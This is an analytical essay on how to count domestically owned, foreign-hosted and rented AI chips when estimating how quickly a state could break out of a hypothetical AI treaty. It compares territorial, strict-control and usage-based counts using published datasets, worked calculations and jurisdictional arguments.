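# Counting rented and foreign-controlled compute in estimates of national AI breakout capacity

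## What a breakout estimate measures and where foreign-controlled chips enter it

A breakout estimate is the time a state would need to build an AI system banned by an international agreement if it violated or withdrew from that agreement. The estimate depends mainly on compute, the computing capacity of AI chips. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips, and outsiders can count them far more easily than ideas or good engineers. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted treaty texts and modelled how governments would behave under them.

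Compute is hard to count when a state uses chips it does not fully control. Companies and governments in many countries rent capacity from foreign cloud companies. Others host data centers that a foreign company runs or that contain chips imported under conditions set by the US government. The state might lose access to either kind of capacity in a crisis. An analyst could count every chip on the state's territory, only those that no foreign government can switch off, or everything the state can use, including capacity rented abroad. The choice can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

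### Breakout time, detection time and response window

Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break or leave an agreement until it has the prohibited system. Agreements can differ in what they prohibit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race to build more powerful AI. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. In the paper, "breakout" means a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it.

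The last part of that definition depends on how quickly the other parties can react. A breakout time of six months is tolerable if rivals need one month to notice a violation and two to react, but not if they need nine months in all. Detection time is the interval from the start of the violation until another party finds it. The response window is the time a country has to act on a secret advance. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) computes this window as the time the cheater needs minus the time the other side needs to put its response into effect. Detection has to happen within that window. Gan measures the cheater's time up to the point where it draws level with a paused rival, whereas a treaty with a fixed threshold would measure it up to the end of the banned training run, but the subtraction is the same. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at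 the start of a pause to 5.74 months two years in, because compute keeps growing while research stands still.

A government that signs gives up its own progress for some assurance that it will learn of cheating in time. If detection takes longer than the window, that assurance is worth very little, and each side has a reason to cheat before the other does. Detection also depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues think that data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

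The idea of breakout comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one weapon. Gan traces the response window to a 1989 US assessment of the START missile talks, which distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how slow detection could tempt states to seek a bomb in secret. In one scenario, its ten-year risk measure rises by a little over a third if two or three more states try once detection falls behind.

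### The basic formula and its units

For a state whose chips are already running, the core of the estimate is one division:

breakout time = operations the training run needs ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The operations are the additions and multiplications that training consists of. The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other, which limits a real run to a fraction of the advertised speed.

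Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 data center chips, running at half of peak speed, would take to reach the thresholds in their draft. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. It would need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft starts to require monitoring, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities partly because hobbyists can do small runs on them, but a prohibited run would take impractically long.

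Because no state owns only H100s, analysts convert each state's mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, which people often round to 16,000, so a chip with a TPP of 4,000 counts as about a quarter of an H100. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats, which makes the figure hard to inflate by choosing a format.

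The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Scher and colleagues regard these as less important than speed, though their draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster.

Estimates that share a unit can still assume different speeds. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per chip per second. That is about 30 percent more than the effective speed in the 16-chip example, so two analysts could disagree by that much about the same fleet before considering who controls it.

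The numerator is even less certain. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of performance. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which already exceeds their threshold. The formula also leaves out failed runs and the experiments that precede a large training run.

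A breakout estimate also leaves out construction time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data center so far was built in around four months. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. A state that has to build first must add that delay to the running time unless it can rent chips instead, so rented chips probably matter most for states with few of their own.

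### Owned, hosted and rented compute

Owned compute means chips on a state's territory that its own firms or agencies run, with no foreign conditions that could stop their use. xAI's Colossus is a clear example, since an American company runs it in the United States. In March 2025 it was the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion.

Hosted compute is also located on the state's territory, but a foreign company runs it or a foreign government has licensed it under conditions. The best-known example is the 2025 pact between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's top chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42, a state-backed Emirati company, and the rest to US companies. G42 and American partners would also build a 5-gigawatt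 campus. The 400,000 chips a year for US companies are hosted compute, and so are G42's 100,000 as long as US licence conditions apply to them.

Rented compute is capacity that a state or its firms use remotely, on chips located abroad and run by someone else. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, sells such capacity on Nvidia's B200 chips, and Scher and colleagues used its October 2025 prices to calculate what training runs cost. A foreign laboratory that leases those chips gains compute that satellite photographs of its own country would not show. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, warned in *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that cloud computing raises the risk of advanced compute outside China "leaking" into it.

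Some chips fit none of these descriptions. SemiAnalysis reported that G42's data center arm was scouting a 100-megawatt site in Turkey. The UAE would not be renting that capacity from anyone, but the Turkish government could shut down the site.

An invented state shows how much the sorting matters. Suppose it owns 40,000 H100-equivalents, hosts 35,000 and rents 25,000, and that the prohibited system needs 10²⁷ operations. At the effective speed in the 16-chip example, the formula gives:

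| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip on its territory | 75,000 | 156 days |
| Only chips that no foreign government can switch off | 40,000 | 292 days |
| All compute it can use, rented capacity included | 100,000 | 117 days |

Each row assumes that the counted chips run to the end and that the others contribute nothing. If the foreign chips ran for a while and then stopped, the estimate would normally fall between 117 and 292 days.

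### Four parties with a lever over the same chip

In a hall on the Emirati campus where an American cloud company runs Nvidia chips, the Emirates is the host state. It controls the land, police and electricity supply, and can close or seize the hall. The cloud company is the operator and can lock a customer out remotely. Nvidia, the chipmaker, can withhold repairs, replacement parts and software updates, though this pressure works slowly. The US government granted the export licence and can withdraw it. It can also give orders to the operator and Nvidia, which are both subject to US law.

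*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that the country where a data center stands, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over it. The host country relies on the territorial principle, under which a state governs conduct on its own soil. The operator's home government relies on nationality, and can use the company to keep records, check what customers do with the chips, or enforce a rule at a data center abroad. Foreign control may therefore shorten detection time as well as threaten the supply of chips, since an operator can notice a huge training job on its own machines.

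The chipmaker's leverage might become much stronger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists on-chip location checks, shared control by several parties, and remote enforcement as options for future export controls. None of these is ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress more than a year after that estimate appeared.

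Being able to restrict access to chips is also different from doing so. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of a scenario for a US-China slowdown, Friedman argues that host governments, cloud providers and equipment makers have their own interests and would bargain over exemptions, technology and security guarantees. An estimate that assumes Washington alone decides whether foreign-controlled chips are available leaves out this bargaining.

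### How soon at the earliest, and how much for certain

A state's rivals want to know the earliest it could break out. If they overestimate its breakout time, they will respond too late, so they have reason to count any chip that might keep running long enough to matter. The state itself wants to know what capacity it can rely on. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes that export controls, sanctions and the concentration of platforms let outsiders restrict access to compute, and that many regions therefore want to reduce their exposure. A state that counts on rented chips and then loses them is left with an unfinished model and a publicly known violation.

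In the table, the rivals would look first at 117 days and the planner at 292. Both figures can be right, but using one for the other's purpose is a mistake, such as offering 292 days as reassurance to a neighbor who doesn't know how quickly the supplier government would act. It also matters which rival is asking, because Washington knows its own intentions about an Emirati data center, while Beijing has to guess whether Washington would cut off a partner.

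No published estimate of AI breakout capacity appears to discount chips for the risk that a foreign government could switch them off. Gan's model gives each country a single path of research capacity. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) charts chips by owner or operator and lists renters separately to avoid double counting. This suits an industry survey but does not show which state could use the chips in a breakout.

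Plan A, the slowdown scenario that Friedman attacks, comes closest to discounting chips held abroad. Under that plan, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy its chips as it left, and both would fall back on agreed reserves of compute at home. This effectively values the chips abroad at zero after a breakdown. But Plan A is a proposal about where to build, and it assumes the chips would be lost without estimating how likely the loss is or how fast it would happen. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores that they would make their own decisions.

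Scher and colleagues come closest to a rule for assigning chips to states. Their draft makes each party responsible for the large clusters "within their jurisdiction". The American-run data hall in Abu Dhabi would count for the Emirates if jurisdiction means territory, and for the United States if it follows the operator's nationality.

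## The case for counting every chip on a state's territory

A territorial count assigns every chip to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns or runs it or what conditions came with the export licence.

The case for counting every chip on a state's territory is that the state can seize them by force. An Emirati court could order the operator of the American-run hall in Abu Dhabi to hand over the building, and soldiers could enter it the same day if the company refused. The chips would need no shipping, import licence or new power line. A cautious rival therefore has reason to assume that the government would take them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) calls territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that small states possess as well as large ones. A state can also write laws that reach data centers abroad, but it may struggle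 to enforce them and other states may contest them.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can also verify a territorial count more easily than the alternatives. Compute is a bounded physical resource, so governments can track its location in ways they cannot track data, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on where democracies should build data centers. Each chip is in exactly one country, so national totals don't count it twice. Rentals are much harder to track because the customer can change from one day to the next.

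Electricity use gives observers a rough check on chip numbers. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. But the ratio changes as chips improve. Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's rough entry for it assumes 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about 2029, or 400 watts each. An analyst who applied the Colossus ratio to that site would miss almost three-quarters of its compute. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips directly. Host governments can also collect the figures themselves, and Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

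A rival could also use a list of sites to identify what to attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

### Two datasets that sort compute by location

Two main public datasets sort compute by location. Lehdonvirta and colleagues built theirs to find out which governments could enforce AI rules at the data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks the growth, cost and ownership of large systems, and suggests that intelligence on other countries' compute could help verify future AI agreements. Neither team estimates breakout times, so applying their counts to breakout is an inference.

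In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of cloud regions, the groups of connected data centers in one area that customers choose between when they rent computing power. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every region and record which of five Nvidia chip types customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly half. The H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available in eight American regions and one in the Netherlands.

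They then grouped countries by the best chip on offer. The United States, China and 15 others had H100s or the older A100s, which are suitable for training. Another 13 had only the 2017 V100, which is better suited to running finished models, and the rest of the world had no AI chips on offer. The UAE was in the last group because none of its three cloud regions offered AI chips, though this was well before the 2025 pact.

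The census's big weakness for estimating breakout is that it counts regions, not chips. A region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The team interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none was willing or able to give chip numbers, although they generally agreed that American regions held more. The census also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips (TPUs). It found three regions with AI chips in Australia, four in South Korea and one in Italy, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips in any of these countries in 2026. Both findings could be right, because a provider can offer a chip in very small quantities. Calculating breakout time requires a number of chips, and the census can show only whether there were any on a state's territory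 to take.

Pilz and colleagues come much closer to what the formula needs. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one contiguous campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system when it started operating. By March 2025 that meant a minimum of about 2,000 H100-equivalents. They ran automated web searches in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and added searches for individual countries. They then used a language model to extract names and chip counts and checked the candidates by hand. Removing planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases left 470 systems for their country comparison.

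| Host | H100-equivalents in the dataset, March 2025 | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | about 75% |
| China | 110,000 | about 15% |
| European Union | 50,000 | under 5% |

Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives the same shares for the United States and China as of May 2025, the latest date for which it has published them. It updated the underlying database in March 2026, according to its *AI data centers* page. The page also reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the May 2025 shares could be well out of date.

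The shares are probably more reliable than the totals, but breakout time depends on the totals. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity and that each country's true figure is likely five to ten times higher. With the dataset's 110,000 H100-equivalents, running at the effective speed used earlier for the invented state, China would need 106 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations. With five to ten times as many chips, it would need 11 to 21 days. This undercount affects the estimate far more than any dispute about who controls a particular data center.

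Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes between 20 and 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share of global AI compute at roughly a quarter. It includes about 3 percent of the Nvidia chips that public estimates attribute to the Chinese company ByteDance, and none of Tencent's. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with a market research estimate and found that overall coverage in China was still 10 to 20 percent, similar to coverage elsewhere. They warn that adding a single system can shift the distribution. Omissions matter most for small states, where one missed campus could hold most of the country's compute.

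Differing definitions of an H100-equivalent also make totals hard to compare. Pilz and colleagues take each system's speed in the lowest-precision number format its chips support and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A chip without 8-bit support therefore counts for half as much as it would under the 16-bit definition that Scher and colleagues use. The Pilz paper gives China's total as 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second, apparently in the 16-bit format. That would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents under the treaty draft's definition, compared with 110,000 in the dataset.

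Any national total also assumes that the state can use all its chips for one training run. This is more plausible than it used to be, since Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several supercomputers. But Pilz and colleagues have no data on the connections between campuses, and a state with poor connections would take longer to train a model than its total suggests.

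### A Gulf host and a state that rents

Epoch AI's database lists the planned Gulf campuses under the countries where they will stand. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi appears under the UAE with about 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, although its listed users include American companies as well as G42. Epoch describes that number as a very rough estimate from the stated power capacity, and it leaves planned sites out of its published shares. Once Stargate UAE is running, however, a territorial count would credit the UAE with all 2.5 million of its H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in under five days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, the shortest time among the ten countries they modelled, not counting any delays from the war with Iran.

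Two hypothetical states show the effect most clearly. Each owns 10,000 H100-equivalents at home. One, a Gulf state, also hosts 240,000 on campuses run by US companies. The other rents 240,000 from data centers abroad. Both want to perform 10²⁷ operations.

| State | Chips a territorial count includes | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf host | 250,000 | 47 days |
| Renter | 10,000 | 1,170 days |

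The renter appears to need more than three years. Yet its own firms and agencies use 250,000 H100-equivalents every day, while the American campuses in the Gulf state might mostly serve customers in other countries. If nobody cut off the rented chips, the renter could also finish in 47 days. A territorial count would still include the 240,000 chips, but under the wrong state for this purpose. If they were in the Netherlands, they would shorten the Dutch breakout time.

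Large-scale renting is technically easy. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so providers have little reason to spread their training capacity around the world. The team concluded that developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to American cloud regions without a significant loss of performance. A wealthy state with no AI chips at home could therefore train large models for years while its territorial count stayed at zero.

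Foreign investment produces a similar mismatch. France and the UAE are planning a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion, with money from an Emirati investment fund. Any chips installed in France would count as French, whatever share of them Emirati firms had paid for or reserved.

### Possession and control

The main objection is that a chip's location does not show who can run it or who can stop it. Researchers who count by location accept this. Pilz and colleagues note that many of the systems they count are available through the cloud, so location does not directly determine access, and that some owners are headquartered in another country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the nationality of cloud providers, which would produce a different map of the same regions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft data center in Kenya,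 which would still be largely foreign-operated. Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there and would depend on foreign suppliers for chips and networking equipment.

The objection is stronger for breakout than for regulation. A government can stop a training run on its soil by cutting the electricity, without the operator's help. To carry out its own run, it needs working accounts, software and people who know the system. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country hosting even a single-digit share of global compute could gain leverage like that of an OPEC member, provided it could credibly take the capacity offline. That leverage is real, but being able to shut down a data center doesn't enable a state to train a model there. Much of the territorial count's plausibility comes from the power to shut data centers down.

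Defenders of the count can reply that a worst-case estimate should ignore promises of foreign control. An American operator controls a data centre in Abu Dhabi through contracts, licence conditions and remote access. These work only if the company or Washington chooses to act before the run is finished, and Beijing can only guess whether they would. If China wrongly left the chips out, it would respond too late, which is worse than preparing for a threat that never arrives because the Emirates couldn't use them. On this view, only very strong evidence that a host would struggle to run seized machines should lengthen the estimated breakout time.

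This is a good reason for a distrustful rival to start with the territorial number, but the number works poorly for other purposes. A Gulf state that accepted strict foreign controls over its campuses would have the same estimated breakout time as one that was training engineers to take them over. The first state would get no credit for accepting the controls, and its neighbors would get no warning from the estimate if its behavior changed. Large hosts would also always look close to breakout, which could lead rivals to demand limits on hosting even where the host has little practical ability to use the chips.

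The worst-case reply also fails to justify leaving out chips that a state's companies rent abroad. If China cannot trust Washington to shut down a data hall in Abu Dhabi in time, it also cannot trust Washington to cut off a foreign customer renting chips in Texas. A consistently cautious rival would have to count both, but the territorial count includes the whole hall in the UAE's total and none of the rented chips in the total for the customer's country.

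## The case for counting only chips no foreign government can switch off

A strict count credits a state only with chips that no other government can stop it from using, which in practice means chips it owns. It therefore leaves out both the American-run hall in Abu Dhabi and the chips that a foreign customer rents in Texas. The Gulf host and the renter each own 10,000 H100-equivalents, so under this count each would need 1,170 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

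The case for this count is that the US government would have more reason than ever to cut off a foreign customer's chips during a breakout, when the customer needed them most. The customer would be using them to build a system that Washington had agreed to ban. In normal years an American cloud company wants to keep the chips running because the customer pays for them, so good service in those years is weak evidence of what would happen in a breakout. A planner who relied on all 250,000 chips could have only 10,000 left a few weeks into the run.

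A treaty could add to the pressure. If the draft by Scher and colleagues were in force and jurisdiction depended on the operator's nationality, the United States would be violating the treaty for as long as an American company kept running the banned job.

Under the strict count, a state also has a longer estimated breakout time if it accepts foreign control of its chips, whereas the territorial count is the same whoever controls them. If a Gulf state bought out the American operators of its data center campuses, for example, its estimated breakout time would fall, and its neighbors would see the change.

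Oddly, the rule would exclude some chips from every country's estimate. Washington can order the operator to lock the Abu Dhabi hall, and the Emirates can cut its electricity, so the hall would count for neither country. The same would be true of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, with perhaps 20 million H100-equivalents. Excluding these chips makes sense when estimating what each state could do alone, but the estimates would miss a breakout that the two governments carried out together.

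### Jurisdiction by nationality

The strict count relies on the nationality principle, which gives the US government authority over the American operator in Abu Dhabi even though the US has no police there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Aris Richardson and seven colleagues, calls such operators "jurisdictional hooks".

The United States and China already apply the principle to data. Their laws compel companies to answer government requests for data wherever they store it. These laws show only that both governments claim authority over what their companies do abroad, because an order to stop serving a customer would need a separate legal basis.

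### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

To find out how far this authority reaches, Richardson and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in 2024 to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They searched by hand where it gave no clear answer, then reviewed every entry themselves. Their dataset, which ends in the third quarter of 2024, covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of investment. They left out the United States because its data centers are already under American jurisdiction.

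For each project, the team recorded the nationality of the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided its cloud service. Firms that only supplied money or hardware did not count as operators. Few projects had published chip numbers, so the team used investment as a stand-in for compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
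|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Outside the United States, American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the total investment. Projects run by host-country firms account for only 11 percent. Even if every unidentified operator turned out to be a local firm, and every Chinese-run project were in China, the domestic share would reach only 52 percent. A strict count would therefore remove between about half and nine-tenths of this investment, before accounting for foreign conditions on locally run chips.

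Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's capacity is within Washington's reach. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts 54 percent of it on American soil. Adding 48 percent of the remainder, the share with American operators, gives 76 percent. Using the AI figure of 56 percent instead gives 80 percent. Both totals treat every unidentified operator as non-American. If all of them were American, the first total would be 93 percent.

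The team calls this a rough initial estimate, and there are several reasons for caution:

- Investment is an imperfect measure of compute. Large buyers get discounts, and construction costs differ between countries.
- The dataset includes planned projects, some of which will never open. About 12 percent of all projects had already met serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations. Planned projects may also explain many of the missing operators, since developers often name one late.
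- Some governments, China's especially, underreport their computing projects, which would make the American share look too large.
- Searching for "sovereign" projects may have favored those that governments advertise, and missed ordinary commercial data centers.

The data also predate the 2025 pact with the Emirates. If built at the planned scale, the Gulf campuses would probably raise the American share by value, because the pact reserves most of the chips for US companies.

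### Where the chips are, who owns the data center, who made the chips

Operator nationality is one of several possible tests. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They extended the earlier census of cloud regions from six providers to nine by adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine cover about 70 percent of the global market.

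ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a trade press report on the study, reports 225 cloud regions, of which 132 have AI chips. These 132 are in 33 countries, 24 of which have chips suitable for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* sorts the same 132 regions by where the operator is based.

| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run worldwide |
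|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (second column: all Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

The European Union hosts more AI regions than the United States, but non-European companies run at least 21 of the 27. Hawkins and colleagues find that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions run by their own companies.

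The zero for the rest of the world results partly from the method. All nine providers are American, Chinese or European, so a Korean or Indian cloud company could not appear. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets. Richardson and colleagues, who searched more widely, found over $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Both the old and new censuses count regions rather than chips.

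The third level excludes almost every country. Nvidia supplies most of the chips in the census, and every AI project in Richardson's dataset with published information about its chips used American designs. Nvidia chips run by a French company in Paris count at the first two levels but not the third. China would keep credit for chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies but lose it for every Nvidia chip it has. Only the United States keeps most of its compute, and only if the test considers who designs the chips and not where they are made, because factories in Taiwan make the great majority of them. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole supply chain, from minerals to models, finding that self-sufficiency is infeasible for almost any country.

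A count that puts France, India and Japan all close to zero is useless for comparing them. It also misapplies the test. A breakout estimate depends on whether someone can stop a chip before the run ends, and a chipmaker generally can't stop one already installed in someone else's building. Withholding repairs and spare parts would matter for the renter's 1,170-day run on its own chips but hardly at all for a 47-day run. Until remote shutdown mechanisms become reliable, the second level matters most, and the chipmaker's nationality should affect estimates of how fast a state could add chips but not the count of chips already installed.

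In *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Hawkins and the host Adarsh Ranjan discuss why a yes-or-no view of sovereignty misleads. That criticism is fair when applied to a count that must either include or exclude each chip. A chip that Washington could shut down in a day and one that it could only deny spare parts are both under American influence, but they would contribute very different amounts to a breakout.

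### What a sovereign cloud changes

Cloud companies now sell a partial answer to foreign control called a "sovereign cloud", a service they present as protected from foreign interference. Much of this market grew out of concern about data. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one common form of sovereignty as a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, which in technology mostly means controlling data flows. Control over data does not protect breakout capacity, because stored training data is no use if a foreign government switches off the chips. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many governments are now also asking for full operational control and in some cases majority local ownership.

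In a Stanford survey, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) identify three kinds of AI sovereignty offering from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

In the most basic kind, the hyperscaler still owns and runs the cloud but adds software controls. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems, so Microsoft can't read their data, but it can still cut off their access to the chips. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the companies remain exposed to US jurisdiction. A strict count should therefore exclude these chips.

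Other clouds use a hyperscaler's technology but are run by a local company, and France has two of them. S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, builds on Google's cloud, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT firms, builds on Microsoft's. This changes who can stop the service, because the French company manages administrative access and Washington has no direct authority over it. Google could still withhold software updates, but that would probably take too long to stop a run of a few weeks. A strict count could reasonably include these chips if their export licences carry no conditions that Washington could enforce in time.

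Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is harder to classify. It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's global network, and only EU residents based in the EU operate it. But Amazon owns it outright through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it has narrower legal protection than the partner-run clouds. A US order would go to the parent company, and its effect would depend on whether staff in Germany carried it out, so a planner who wants certainty would leave this cloud out of the count.

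The third kind has no connection to the hyperscaler's global cloud and sometimes none to the internet. Cleared local staff run it inside secure buildings, mostly for defense and intelligence agencies. These chips most clearly belong in the strict count, and the agencies that use them are the most likely to take part in a secret breakout. Their number is unknown because many deployments are classified. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how isolated these deployments are, and note that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a foreign "kill switch".

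Nvidia's offer goes further toward local control. It sells complete data centers, which it calls AI factories, and national telecom companies often run them. By June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. If the local company really runs the site and no enforceable licence conditions apply, the chips count as owned compute, even though they are all American.

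Some governments may make local control a legal requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers with different requirements for European ownership and location, and that it aims to keep non-EU providers from running infrastructure for sensitive workloads. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues that Europe should build more data centers and strengthen its place in the Western system of technology controls instead of excluding providers by nationality. Swapping an American operator for a European one at an existing site would raise a country's strict count without adding any chips. If the rule drove American companies away and no European firm could replace them, total compute would fall and the strict count would not rise.

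### Authority over a company and control of its machines

The strict count assumes that a government with authority over an operator also controls its machines, which may not be true. Richardson and colleagues themselves say that whether a government's claim becomes actual control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. They also expect that Washington would have to negotiate its claims with host countries. The Emirati government could cut the hall's outside network links before an American order took effect, or forbid the operator to obey it. The chips would then still be in Abu Dhabi, powered and undamaged, although the strict count had counted them as zero.

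Defenders of the count can answer that Washington would enforce the order at home, where the company has its headquarters, its executives and much of its property, so it wouldn't need access to the building. The company would very likely comply rather than risk its whole business for one site in the Gulf. Suspending accounts and withdrawing administrators' access is also far easier than running a large training job, so the supplier needs less control over the machines than the host does.

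This reply works well for rented compute. A state that rents chips in Texas cannot seize them, and Washington has authority over both the building and the company. If an American company runs the chips in the Netherlands, either the Dutch or the American government could stop the service. Leaving out rented chips therefore assumes only that one of those governments would act in time.

The reply is weaker for hosted compute. The Gulf state could finish its run in 47 days using every chip on its territory, so Washington would have to notice the violation, issue the order and get the company to carry it out well within that time, against a host that might have prepared for this. Counting the hosted chips as zero therefore relies on a forecast of how two governments and a company would behave. Beijing would have little reason to accept that forecast without evidence, especially if it suspected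 that Washington was content to let its partner finish.

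## The case for counting all the compute a state can use, rented capacity included

A usage count credits a state with every chip that its agencies and companies can run, wherever the chip is. This reverses the territorial result for the two invented states. The renter could finish its run in 47 days, while the Gulf host would need 1,170 days if the American campuses mostly serve customers elsewhere.

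The case for counting rented chips is that access may be cut off too late to matter. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds. A state could rent a cluster for three months, copy the weights when the run finished, lose access the next day, and still have the prohibited system.

### Eighty terabytes in, a few hundred gigabytes out

In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, holding 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights, according to a later passage of the article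 that Slashdot reproduces.

They carried the data in by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The finished model was far smaller. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take 74 days to send and 500 gigabytes about 11 hours. The slow transfer comes at the start, when nobody has a reason to interfere, and a customer who heard that a shutdown was coming could probably copy the model out overnight. The customer could also copy out a half-trained model and continue training it on chips at home.

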